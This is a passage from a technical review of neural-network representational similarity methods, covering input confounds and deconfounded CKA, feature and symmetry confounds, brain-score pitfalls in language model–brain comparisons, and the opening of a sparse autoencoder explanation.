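Restricting the shuffles works when the inputs fall into groups that the analyst can name, but inputs also resemble one another by degrees. Two photographs of boats on open water have similar pixels, a photograph of a harbour differs a little from both, and one of a forest differs a lot. Almost any network preserves some of these similarities and differences, even if it has learned nothing. The inputs are then a confounder, a third factor that makes two representations look alike even when they don't resemble each other in the way claimed.

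### Why random networks resemble each other

Let $x$ and $y$ be two inputs, written as rows of pixel values, and let $W$ be a matrix of random weights with $m$ columns, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance $1/m$. A layer with these weights turns the inputs into $xW$ and $yW$. The average dot product of the results, over all possible draws of the weights, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(xW)(yW)^{\top}\big]=x\,\mathbb{E}\big[WW^{\top}\big]\,y^{\top}=xy^{\top},$$

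which is the dot product of the original inputs. With 1,000 units and normally distributed weights, a single draw typically misses this average by only 3% to 4.5% of the product of the two inputs' lengths. A second network with different random weights approximates the same table of input similarities, so the two networks' tables agree with each other. Adding a ReLU changes the values, but inputs that point in similar directions still end up more alike, on average, than inputs that don't.

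Calibrating against shuffled inputs doesn't remove this inherited similarity. Shuffling breaks it along with everything else, so all of it counts as above chance. Even with a chance threshold as high as 0.52, a raw score of 0.99 between two random networks would still be 0.98 after calibration.

### Subtracting the input similarities

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, used ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, to demonstrate the problem. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a network trained on ImageNet. In the first layer, linear CKA was 0.99 between the random networks. It was only 0.95 between the original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, although these two should share many simple visual features. After they corrected for the inputs, the random pair scored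 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

To make the correction, the analyst computes a similarity table for the raw inputs, $K_0$, in the same way as the table $K$ for a representation. The next step is to find the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits $K$ and subtract it:

$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K_0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{0,ij}\,K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}K_{0,ij}^2}.$$

The analyst does this separately for the model and the target, then compares the two remainders with CKA or RSA. The resulting scores are called deconfounded CKA (dCKA) and deconfounded RSA (dRSA). dRSA uses tables of Euclidean distances and compares the remainders with Spearman's correlation. Like the original measures, both scores are invariant to rotation and uniform scaling.

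Partial correlation works in much the same way. Suppose the model's table and the target's table each correlate 0.9 with the input table, and 0.85 with each other. If the inputs were their only connection, we would expect a correlation of $0.9\times 0.9=0.81$ between them. The partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.85-0.9\times 0.9}{\sqrt{(1-0.9^2)(1-0.9^2)}}=\frac{0.04}{0.19}\approx 0.21 .$$

For linear CKA with centred tables, the regression gives exactly this before one final adjustment. Subtracting one table from another can produce negative eigenvalues, which a table of dot products never has, so Cui and colleagues set them to zero and rescale the result.

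In the same example, the remainder would be 0.34 if both systems correlated 0.88 with the inputs instead of 0.90, and only 0.02 if they correlated 0.92. So when most of the raw similarity comes from the inputs, a small change in how the analyst measures input similarity can determine whether any similarity between the systems seems to remain.

The first-layer demonstration used only 20 images, so its numbers are better read as an illustration than as estimates. With so few inputs, chance similarity may account for some of the 0.99 and some of the 0.43 that remained after the correction. Two tables without negative eigenvalues never have a negative dot product, so dCKA can't fall below zero, and unrelated remainders will average somewhat above it even after the correction. Gröger and colleagues therefore classify the method as only a partial correction for chance and note that it doesn't account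 for a search over layers. To estimate the chance level for the remainder, an analyst can reorder the inputs in one of the corrected tables and recompute the score.

Another approach corrects the activity before computing any similarities. *Variational Representational Similarity Analysis (vRSA) for M/EEG* (2025) regresses known confounders out of responses estimated from magnetic and electrical brain recordings, then builds the similarity table from what is left. If $C$ has one column for each unwanted variable, such as brightness, the simplest version replaces the activations $X$ with $X-CC^{+}X$, where $C^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $C$. The result can go into any measure, including mKNN and linear predictivity, whereas Cui's method needs a similarity table. But this version removes only linear responses to the variables in $C$, so a unit that responds to the square of brightness would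 keep much of its response.

### Detection block by block

To test the correction more thoroughly, Cui and colleagues trained 50 ResNets from scratch on CIFAR-10 and compared each with a network trained on ImageNet, using the CIFAR-10 test images. They expected the early blocks (groups of two or three convolutional layers) to be similar, because both datasets contain photographs, so networks trained on them should learn the same low-level features. They counted a pair as detected if its similarity score was above the upper limit of the 95% range for pairs of random networks. The table gives the proportion of pairs detected. In each cell, the left number uses random networks made with heavy noise, and the right number uses networks with shuffled weights.

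| Block | CKA | dCKA | RSA | dRSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.18 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.08 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.04 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.02 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
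| Average | 0.24 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.02 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.26 |

The correction clearly helps in the first half of the network, but how much depends on the type of random network. With heavy noise, it raises CKA's average from 0.24 to 0.50. With shuffled weights, ordinary CKA already detects every pair in the first three blocks, and most of the gain comes from block 4.

From block 5 onwards, almost nothing works. Cui and colleagues suggest that the trained networks differ there because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because in the last three blocks the random pairs scored much higher than the trained pairs, both before and after correction. The random networks were still very similar to each other in some way the correction missed. The correction assumes that each representation's table is a multiple of the input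 table plus something independent, which becomes less realistic with every nonlinear layer. A more flexible curve wouldn't solve the problem, since Cui and colleagues found that adding higher powers of the input similarity hardly improved the fit, even in deep layers.

They also tried regressing out the previous layer's table instead of the input table. Average detection for RSA rose from 0.25 to 0.38 with heavy noise and from 0.26 to 0.45 with shuffled weights. For CKA, it fell from 0.50 to 0.45 with heavy noise but rose from 0.51 to 0.62 with shuffled weights. Detection in the deepest blocks remained low. This version also measures something different, because it discards everything the earlier layers learned and compares only what each layer adds.

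The correction is most useful for comparing scores computed on different data sets. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and compared each version with the original on text in its own language. They expected fine-tuning to change the model more for languages less like English, the most common language in its original training data. Ordinary CKA didn't show this pattern. Its scores had a rank correlation of −0.23 with the languages' similarity to English, and it rated the Russian version as surprisingly similar to the original. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the Russian text, which made the two models' representations alike. With dCKA, the correlation was 0.72. The test covers only four languages, but differences between the texts readily explain why ordinary CKA failed.

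Removing input similarity helps less when all the comparisons use the same data set. Among 50 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed, the correlation between representational differences and differences in accuracy on corrupted images was 0.139 for CKA and 0.145 for dCKA. Cui and colleagues expect the two scores to support similar conclusions in this setting.

### When the correction removes too little

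Regression removes only the similarity that the analyst has measured, and pixel similarity is a crude summary of an image. Suppose two random networks inherit nothing but the similarity between the outlines of objects. Each network's table correlates 0.95 with outline similarity, so the two correlate 0.9025 with each other. The analyst corrects for pixel similarity, which correlates 0.8 with outline similarity and is related to the networks only through it. Each network then correlates $0.95\times 0.8=0.76$ with the pixels, and the remainder is

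$$\frac{0.9025-0.76^2}{1-0.76^2}\approx 0.77 .$$

The networks have learned nothing in common, but their corrected score is still high.

*DeGMatch* (2026) found a similar problem in selecting training examples for language models. The method matches examples by their gradients, the directions in which they would change a model's weights. Raw matching scores correlated 0.72 with the length of the example's reasoning. Regressing out length and other measured properties brought this to between −0.11 and −0.17, but structure shared by all the examples still dominated the matching. Checking only that a corrected score no longer correlates with the measured covariate could therefore miss the remaining confounding.

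### Different features with the same geometry

A feature too small to show up in overall pixel similarity can also be a confounder. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built systems that relied on different features and then made those features vary together.

In one example, two systems represent each object as a point on a plane. One compares objects by the distance between them, and the other by the angle between them, measured from the origin. In the first data set, birds cluster around (1, 8) and bicycles around (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 apart and separated by an angle of 76°, so both systems separate the categories and their RSA score is high. In the second data set, the clusters lie around (1, 1) and (8, 8). The distance is still 9.9, but the angle is zero, so the angle-based system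 no longer separates the categories and the score is low, even though neither system has changed.

Dujmović and colleagues next trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images. They trained one network on ordinary images and others on images with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated above 0.9 with the distances between categories in the ordinary network. The pixel-trained networks classified images perfectly with the pixel and at about chance without it, while the pixel made no difference to the ordinary network. Yet on images with the pixel, RSA similarity between the two kinds of network was about as high as between two ordinary networks. It fell sharply when the positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances, or when the test images had no pixel.

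They then repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques. A network that relied entirely on a 5-by-5-pixel patch matched the monkey data as well as a network trained on ImageNet, provided the patch positions followed the monkeys' category distances. The monkeys had seen the images without patches, so their IT responses couldn't have depended on the patches.

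In these experiments, the researchers used the target's own distances to place the pixels, and pixel positions would be unlikely to match those distances in a normal data set. Their last experiment, on human IT cortex, therefore used only the hierarchy of categories. They placed the pixels for animate things near one another and those for inanimate things further away, and arranged faces and bodies in the same way. This was enough for the pixel-trained networks to match the human data as well as a network trained on natural images did. Random positions gave significantly lower scores.

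The hierarchical result is the most worrying for ordinary practice, because many features of natural images follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane. A network that used only texture and a brain that used only shape could therefore arrange the categories in much the same way. Dujmović and colleagues say that researchers would probably infer, mistakenly, that the two rely on the same features. Their experiments show only that this mistake is possible, since they added the misleading feature themselves, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown that such features produced any published result.

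Regressing out pixel similarity would probably not have revealed the problem with the pixel-trained networks. A single pixel hardly affects the similarity of two whole images, but it can be the main source of variation in the activity of a network that depends on it. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that statistical corrections in general can solve the problem, because in natural images the experimenter usually doesn't know which feature to correct for.

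### Separating features by design

An analyst who suspects that a particular feature explains the similarity can choose stimuli in which it varies independently of the feature the claim is about. In the earlier example, one system groups photographs by category and another responds only to the amount of green. If every animal stands on grass and every vehicle on a road, the two systems produce identical distances, and the RSA score is 1. The analyst can fix this by crossing the features, with equal numbers of animals on grass, animals on roads, vehicles on grass and vehicles on roads.

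The number of photographs also affects the score. Suppose each system places two photographs at distance 0 if they match on its feature and at distance 1 if they don't. With one photograph of each type, the RSA score is −0.5 instead of zero, because no two photographs match on both features. With ten of each type, there are 780 pairs, and the score is −0.03. A substantial positive score between a model and a target on these 40 photographs therefore can't be explained by one system using category and the other using green.

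*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) used stimuli of this kind, in which three features were uncorrelated, and its RSA comparisons used ten images for each combination of features. Dujmović and colleagues also recommend controversial stimuli, which Golan and colleagues designed to elicit contrasting predictions from different models. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* calls for experiments that manipulate images to remove the confounding, rather than using existing collections. However, crossed stimuli are often artificial, and a system may process a car on a lawn or a textured silhouette differently from an ordinary photograph.

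Crossing features in the stimuli doesn't give them equal influence on the representations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks trained to compute known features. Ideally, networks trained on the same two features would have the highest RSA scores, followed by those that shared one feature. But RSA could be misleading because some features dominated the representations even when the networks also used others. Two networks might score high on crossed stimuli because they share one dominant feature, even if everything else they compute differs.

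If the recordings already exist, an analyst can't change the experiment's design but can use a measure that ignores variation irrelevant to the task. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proposes comparing two systems only along the dimensions that matter for a decision. In a simulation, RSA quickly levelled off as similarity unrelated to the task dominated. But for pairs of real vision models, the new measure correlated strongly with RSA, so the choice of measure may not always change the conclusion.

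Conclusions from any stimulus set, crossed or not, apply only to the inputs that the set represents. Yamins and Nayebi make this point formally for CKA. A score computed on a finite set of inputs may not hold for the rest of the task unless those inputs are enough to determine how the representations behave across the whole task.

### When the correction removes too much

Two systems can genuinely resemble each other because both preserve the structure of their inputs. A network can discard that structure, and training often makes it do so. If a model and a brain region both keep similar images close together, while other regions don't, the match reflects how they process images. Cui and colleagues accept that in some neuroscience applications the input structure is a feature that analysts should not remove.

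Regression also can't separate inherited similarity from learned similarity when they coincide. Photographs of ships tend to be alike because most of them contain a lot of blue. Two networks that have learned to recognise ships will place these photographs together, and so will two networks that merely pass on the colour. The regression attributes the overlap to the inputs in both cases. A low corrected score doesn't show that the networks learned nothing in common, because what they learned may group the images in the same way as their pixels do.

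Some philosophers would object to any correction. According to holism, a representation gets its content from its relations to the other representations in its system. If two systems have the same distances between inputs, they therefore represent those inputs similarly by definition, whichever features they use. Dujmović and colleagues reply that a holist still has to explain why the score changes so much with the stimuli. They also point out that most psychologists and neuroscientists want to know which features a system uses, such as shape or surface reflectance, which can't be determined from the distances alone.

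The objection is strongest when the claim is only about geometry. If an analyst claims that two systems arrange these particular images in the same way, the uncorrected score is the relevant one. If the claim is that training led the systems to the same arrangement, the inherited part must be removed, and a comparison with random networks helps to show how large it is. In either case, reporting the raw score, the corrected score and each system's correlation with the inputs is useful. Suppose correction lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.21, and the trained systems correlate 0.9 with the inputs. If random networks with the same architecture also correlate 0.9, preserving the input structure doesn't require training. If they correlate only 0.3, the preserved structure depends on training, and subtracting it would hide the result.

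### Equivalent codes that score as different

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found that the inputs can also make a similarity score too low. They considered inputs with a symmetry, such as edges whose orientations are all equally common and important.

Their simplest example has four units with preferred directions 90° apart. Each unit's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the angle is more than 90°. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same amount gives an equally good code, from which a linear readout can still recover the stimulus perfectly, but it changes the similarities between stimuli. With the units at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, stimuli at 0° and 90° each activate one unit, and their dot product is 0. If the units rotate by 45°, each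 stimulus activates two units, one of which they share, and the dot product rises to 0.5. CKA between the original and rotated codes on four evenly spaced stimuli is only 0.82.

The same thing happened in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct rotated versions of one handwritten character. A network's performance had no clear relation to where its units' preferred angles fell (correlation 0.03), but CKA between two networks dropped steeply as their preferred angles became more misaligned (correlation −0.91).

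They also show that Cui's correction can't remove this effect in general. The correction subtracts a multiple of one input table from each network's table, and the input table contains no information about the units' preferred directions. Two networks can therefore have a low dCKA even though they support exactly the same tasks, as long as those tasks treat all directions alike. If a task gives the vertical a special role, the difference between the codes may matter.

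It is uncertain how often this affects real comparisons. In the simple model, the variation in normalised similarity between stimuli 90° apart falls from 0.5 with four units to about 0.02 with 16 units of the same tuning width. But training can make many units nearly identical or silent, so that even a wide layer behaves like one with four units. CKA also varied with rotation in three standard pretrained image models. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth present this only as proof that the effect can occur in such models, since they may not treat all rotations alike. A measure unaffected by this variation would have to be built around the symmetry, so the analyst would need to know the symmetry in advance.

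## Comparing a language model with a brain against trivial predictors

A language model can match a brain for trivial reasons besides similarities among the inputs. Brain recordings drift over minutes and can ramp up during a sentence or story. A language model's activations also change with position in a text, so a regression may link the two even if they process language quite differently. Most comparisons between language models and brains use linear predictivity, which increases with any shared direction, whatever its source.

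### Computing a brain score

A researcher gives people and a language model the same text. The model produces a vector of activations for each token (a word or part of a word), but one brain scan may cover a whole sentence, so the researcher reduces the vectors to one by adding them, averaging them or keeping only the last. For each voxel or electrode, the researcher then fits weights that predict the recorded response from this vector. Most studies use ridge regression, which penalises large weights, because a layer often has more units than there are responses to fit. For example, the language model GPT2-XL has 1,600 units per layer, while one common experiment has 384 sentences.

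The brain score measures how well these weights predict responses that played no part in the fitting, either as a correlation or as the out-of-sample

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y_{\text{train}})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is a held-out response, $\hat y_i$ is its prediction and $\bar y_{\text{train}}$ is the average response in the training data. A score of zero means that the model predicts no better than this average. Researchers usually average the scores over voxels and people, and report the best layer.

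Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1. Suppose only 10% of a voxel's variance repeats when a person reads the same sentences again. An $R^2$ of 0.03 is then 30% of what any model could explain. This 10% limit is the noise ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) points out that without it, a raw score mixes the quality of the model with the reliability of the data.

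In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models on three data sets. GPT2-XL scored highest, reaching 100% of the noise ceiling on one data set. Models better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores. Untrained models did surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that predicting upcoming words shapes how the brain understands language, and that the transformer architecture may favour brain-like computation.

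### How shuffled test sets reward a predictor that ignores the text

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same data.

| Data set | Recording | People | Text | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira, larger experiment | fMRI | 9 | 96 short passages, read | 384 sentences |
| Pereira, smaller experiment | fMRI | 6 | 72 short passages, read | 243 sentences |
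| Fedorenko | electrodes on the brain (ECoG) | 5 | 52 separate sentences, read | 416 words |
| Blank | fMRI | 5 | 8 stories, heard | 1,317 scans |

Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, which randomly assign individual sentences or scans to the training and test sets, so a test sentence usually has neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Contiguous splits hold out whole passages, sentences or stories.

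Suppose a voxel's response doesn't depend on the text. Its response to each sentence is the sum of a slow drift, which is the same for all four sentences in a passage, and independent noise, each with variance 1. If three sentences from a passage are in the training set, we can predict the response to the fourth by averaging the responses to those three. The error variance is $1+\tfrac13$ and the total variance is 2, so $R^2=1-1.33/2\approx 0.33$. This predictor uses only which passage a sentence came from, and it explains a third of the variance when passages are split between training and test sets but none when whole passages are held out.

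Feghhi and colleagues built such a predictor, the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM), which does not use the words in the sentences. It starts with one column per sentence, containing a 1 for that sentence and 0 everywhere else, and blurs each 1 over neighbouring sentences in the same passage. Sentences therefore share features only with others from the same passage.

With shuffled splits, OASM outscored GPT2-XL in both Pereira experiments. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the larger experiment and 62.7% in the smaller one. On the Fedorenko data, where it worked with words within sentences, it accounted for 56.8%. On the Blank data, its $R^2$ was more than 100 times GPT2-XL's. With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL predicted the Blank data no better than chance.

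Sentences in a passage share a topic, so OASM may capture some variance that comes from language, and this overlap doesn't prove that GPT2-XL was predicting only drift. Shuffled splits can't separate drift from language, and they can also reverse a conclusion. In the Pereira data, GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored best with shuffled splits, and its middle layers did with contiguous splits. The layer scores from the two kinds of split had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

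The mistake seems concentrated in work on these data sets. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings of people processing language and found shuffled splits in only one. Researchers can now avoid the problem on the older data too. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) used the public Brain-Score benchmark, with test sets grouped by context for all but one set of sentences, and averaged over all twelve layers to avoid picking a favourable one.

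### Fitting cheap predictors alongside the model

Contiguous splits remove the advantage of knowing which passage a sentence came from, but not that of knowing its length or its place in the passage. Those features carry over to new passages. To find out what a model adds to them, the analyst can follow the procedure that Feghhi and colleagues used, with small refinements:

1. Split the data by whole passages, sentences or stories.
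2. List the cheap predictors before fitting anything. For written text, these include position, number of words and static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. For speech, they also include loudness and the times at which words begin.
3. Choose the ridge penalties and the model's layer using only the training data.
4. Fit the cheap predictors alone, the model alone and both together.
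5. Compute $R^2$ for all three regressions on the same held-out responses.
6. Subtract the cheap predictors' score from the joint score. The difference is the variance that only the model explains.

Variance partitioning compares the scores of the model, the trivial predictors and both together. Suppose these are 0.20, 0.18 and 0.21. The model adds $0.21-0.18=0.03$ to the trivial predictors, and they add $0.21-0.20=0.01$ to the model. Either could explain the remaining 0.17 of the variance. The trivial predictors therefore account for $1-0.03/0.20=85\%$ of the model's score.

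The subtraction only works with $R^2$, because correlations don't add up this way. If the three numbers in the example were correlations, the shares of variance would be roughly their squares, 0.040, 0.032 and 0.044. The model's own contribution would then be about 0.012, or 29% of its score instead of 15%.

Joint ridge regression with a single penalty tends to underweight a one-column predictor, such as sentence length, when it is combined with 1,600 columns of activations. Feghhi and colleagues used banded ridge regression, which gives each group of predictors its own penalty. A joint fit to noisy data can still predict worse than a fit to only some of the predictors, so they also reported scores that use the best combination of predictors for each voxel. For scores meant to include the language model, they chose only among combinations that contained it.

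### Why an untrained model predicts brain activity

An untrained GPT2-XL has random weights, but its activations still reflect a sentence's length and position. Its nonlinear step turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. When a researcher sums the token vectors, each token adds to this positive part, so the total reflects the sentence's length. GPT2-XL also adds a vector for each position to its inputs. These vectors are random before training, but sentences in the same position get the same ones, which makes their activations similar.

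Feghhi and colleagues tested whether sentence length and position could account for the untrained model's ability to predict brain activity. With contiguous splits on the Pereira data, these two features together predicted brain activity better than any combination that included the untrained model. They accounted for 98.4% of the variance the model explained in the larger experiment and 100% in the smaller one. After correction for multiple tests, adding the model to these features didn't significantly improve the prediction of any voxel.

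A trained model could beat an untrained one just by tracking length and position more accurately, so these two features belong in the joint regression even when the analyst also reports an untrained baseline.

### What remains for trained models

Feghhi and colleagues then added richer predictors step by step. The table shows how much of trained GPT2-XL's explained variance each set accounted for in the Pereira experiments.

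| Predictors | Larger experiment | Smaller experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + word senses in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The trivial predictors left about 10% of GPT2-XL's score unexplained in the larger experiment and 2% in the smaller one. These figures use the best combination of predictors for each voxel. With one combination for all voxels, adding GPT2-XL raised the $R^2$ in the larger experiment from 0.0268 to 0.0319, a gain equal to 16% of its own score of 0.0315. So the unexplained share depends partly on how the analyst handles overfitting.

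The predictors in the lower rows of the table aren't trivial in the same sense as sentence length. The measure of sentence structure was computed by averaging GPT2-XL's representations of 100 sentences with the same grammar but different content words. Someone who claims that the model and the brain both represent grammar would count this measure's success as evidence. If static word embeddings explain the match, that undermines a claim about how words combine in context but supports a claim that both systems represent word meanings.

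Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to 45 models. When they used contiguous splits and the best way of combining token vectors for each model, better next-word prediction was no longer associated with higher brain scores among models that use context. Left-to-right models also no longer scored consistently higher than bidirectional ones. Part of their earlier advantage had come from keeping only the last token's vector. With that method, left-to-right models scored significantly higher in 51.1% of the pairwise comparisons on the Pereira data, but in fewer than 10% when the researchers added or averaged the vectors.

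Position and word rate, plus static embeddings for the Pereira data, accounted for over 80% of the variance GPT2-XL explained on all three data sets. GPT2-XL improved significantly on these simple predictors in about 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes. Its remaining advantage still appears real on the Pereira data, where it scored significantly higher than the simple predictors across participants with two of the three methods of combining tokens.

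These results may also understate what the models share with the brain. The data sets are small, and overfitting hurts a predictor with thousands of features more than one with five. A word's position can also correlate with linguistic processing. In the Fedorenko recordings, activity in many electrodes rises from word to word as people build up the meaning of a sentence, so removing everything that correlates with position may remove a genuine resemblance along with the artefact.

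### Claims of alignment on other recordings

Larger data sets give a more favourable picture of language models. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) examines the order of processing in models and brains. Three people each listened to ten hours of audiobooks while a scanner recorded their brains' magnetic signals (MEG). The researchers reversed the usual regression and predicted model activations from brain activity at each moment around the start of a word. They then correlated each layer's depth with the time when its activations were best predicted.

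Averaged over nine models, this correlation was 0.99, with deeper layers matching later brain activity. Untrained versions showed no such order and matched the brain very poorly. In a family of models that differed only in size, the correlation rose from a non-significant 0.44 with 14 million parameters to 0.96 with 12 billion. For another model, it rose from 0.19 without context to 0.93 with 1,000 words of context.

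Sentence length and position can't easily explain these results, because the untrained models would have encoded them too. But a correlation over nine layers reflects only how regular the order is. If each layer peaked one millisecond after the previous one, the correlation would also be 1. The order could also arise more simply, because deeper layers contain more information about the next word, which in speech arrives a few hundred milliseconds later. Brain activity evoked by hearing that word could therefore match the deeper layers best at later times. Raugel and colleagues found the order for both predictable and surprising words, but their main analyses don't remove features of the following word. Regressing those features out of each layer before the comparison would separate the two explanations.

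Other studies have changed the training data. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared models trained on text with models trained on protein sequences with the same objective. The protein models scored 0.03 or less, while the weakest text model scored 0.23. Protein models control well for architecture and objective, so this shows that the resemblance depends on learning from language. But static word embeddings are also learned from language, so the comparison doesn't control well for word meaning.

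*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) took the opposite approach and trained models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their language modelling performance. The models became worse at linguistic tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar, which the paper presents as evidence that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. But the training may have removed word information that both the brain scores and the tasks depend on. A model could use such information without organising it as the brain does.

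*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the procedure above. Every regression includes a simple predictor, surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to a word before it appeared. The study compared surprisal alone with surprisal plus selected model features, and replicated its main results on nine spoken stories, testing on stories left out of the fitting. These recordings expand on the Blank data, where GPT2-XL had been at chance. A small set of features recurred across language regions, so researchers can examine specific features as well as a total score.

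Surprisal also complicates the claim that larger models are more brain-like. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found that surprisal from larger models was a worse predictor of both story and Pereira recordings. This doesn't contradict Raugel's result, because surprisal is one number taken from a model's output and Raugel compared internal activations. But anyone claiming that larger models match the brain better needs to specify which part of the model they mean.

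*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) used three other collections of recordings and stricter controls, and its result was more negative. One control shifted the model's features in time, which keeps their slow drift but breaks their link to the words. Others used random features with the same width or the same autocorrelation. None of the 414 comparisons passed, but the models had a positive raw score in only 35 of them, so in most cases there was no apparent alignment for the controls to explain. Other checks showed that the brain data contained reliable signals, which suggests that the problem may have been how Jia prepared or mapped the model features. The result is therefore weak evidence against alignment, though the controls are worth copying.

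Differences between brain regions can also help test whether a trivial predictor explains a model's match with the brain. Language depends more on the left hemisphere in most people, yet early studies found that language models predicted both hemispheres about equally well. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations* reports that a model comes to predict the left hemisphere better than the right as it acquires grammatical competence. A trivial predictor that affects both hemispheres equally can't produce this difference.

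### What a high regression score fails to identify

Even if a model's score stays high under every control, that doesn't establish which model is the better account of the brain. Schaeffer et al. (2024), in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, argue that neuroscientists never settled what makes a model good and instead used how well it predicts neural data. They describe a case in which the most predictive models were inconsistent with key properties of the neural circuit. In their view, choosing models by regression score has mostly revealed general properties of linear regression. They call this an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people optimise it.

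A vision model's score for predicting brain activity can change even when its outputs don't. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) changed the weights of a trained image classifier while holding its outputs fixed. This could move the classifier's score for predicting 168 recording sites in monkey IT cortex anywhere between 0.618 and 0.719. That range of 0.101 is wider than the 0.075 gap between the best and worst of the trained models compared. A small difference in score is therefore weak evidence that one model's function is more brain-like than another's.

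*System identification of neural systems* (2023) adds that when two models with different architectures score equally well, we can't tell from the score whether the cause is a feature of the architectures, the stimuli or the measure. It cites a comparison of models of face processing in which the winning model relied on operations with no apparent counterpart in neurons and synapses.

The choice of measure can also change which model appears most similar to the brain. Soni and colleagues reported in 2024 that different measures rank models differently, and the title of their July 2026 version, cited by Yamins and Nayebi, says that conclusions "depend strongly on the chosen similarity measure". Suppose, as an invented example, that the brain's activity varies equally along two independent directions. Model A contains both, but the first is ten times as strong as the second. Model B has two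 equally strong directions, one identical to the brain's first and the other correlating 0.8 with its second. With enough data, linear predictivity is 1 for A and 0.82 for B, because regression can rescale A's weak direction. Linear CKA is 0.71 for A and 0.82 for B. A is the better match for a claim about which information is available, and B for a claim about how strongly each system represents that information.

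In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić argues that when RSA uses correlation distance, it picks out different kinds of mechanism in the brain and the network than when it uses Euclidean distance, and that the method doesn't determine which kind matters for recognising objects. Other similarity measures also disagree in practice. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) examined 80 vision models on 69 measures of similarity to human or animal data, both neural and behavioural, and found that the correlation between measures averaged only 0.198.

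*Only Brains Align with Brains* proposes a more demanding test, in which a model of a brain region should reproduce that region's pattern of alignment with the rest of the brain. If one visual area predicts a second area well and a third poorly, a good model of the first should do the same. A model that predicts all three equally well would score high on the first area but fail this test.

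## Counting matched features between networks

CKA, RSA and linear predictivity each give one score for two whole representations. Some researchers instead look for individual features in each network, pair those that seem to be the same, and report the percentage shared. This percentage depends on how the researchers find and pair the features, and on how many pairs would also match in untrained networks, although "42% of the features are shared" sounds easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.42.

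The features can be single units, as in soft matching. But a unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually match the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained on the activations of one layer of another network. The method assumes the superposition hypothesis, which is that the layer represents more features than it has units, with each feature as a direction in activation space and only a few features active at a time.

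Let $x$ be the layer's activations for one token. The SAE computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j z_j\,d_j .$$

The entries of $z$ are the activations of the latents, which are never negative. Each latent $j$ has a decoder direction $d_j$ of length 1, and the reconstruction $\hat x$ is a weighted sum of these directions. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j .$$

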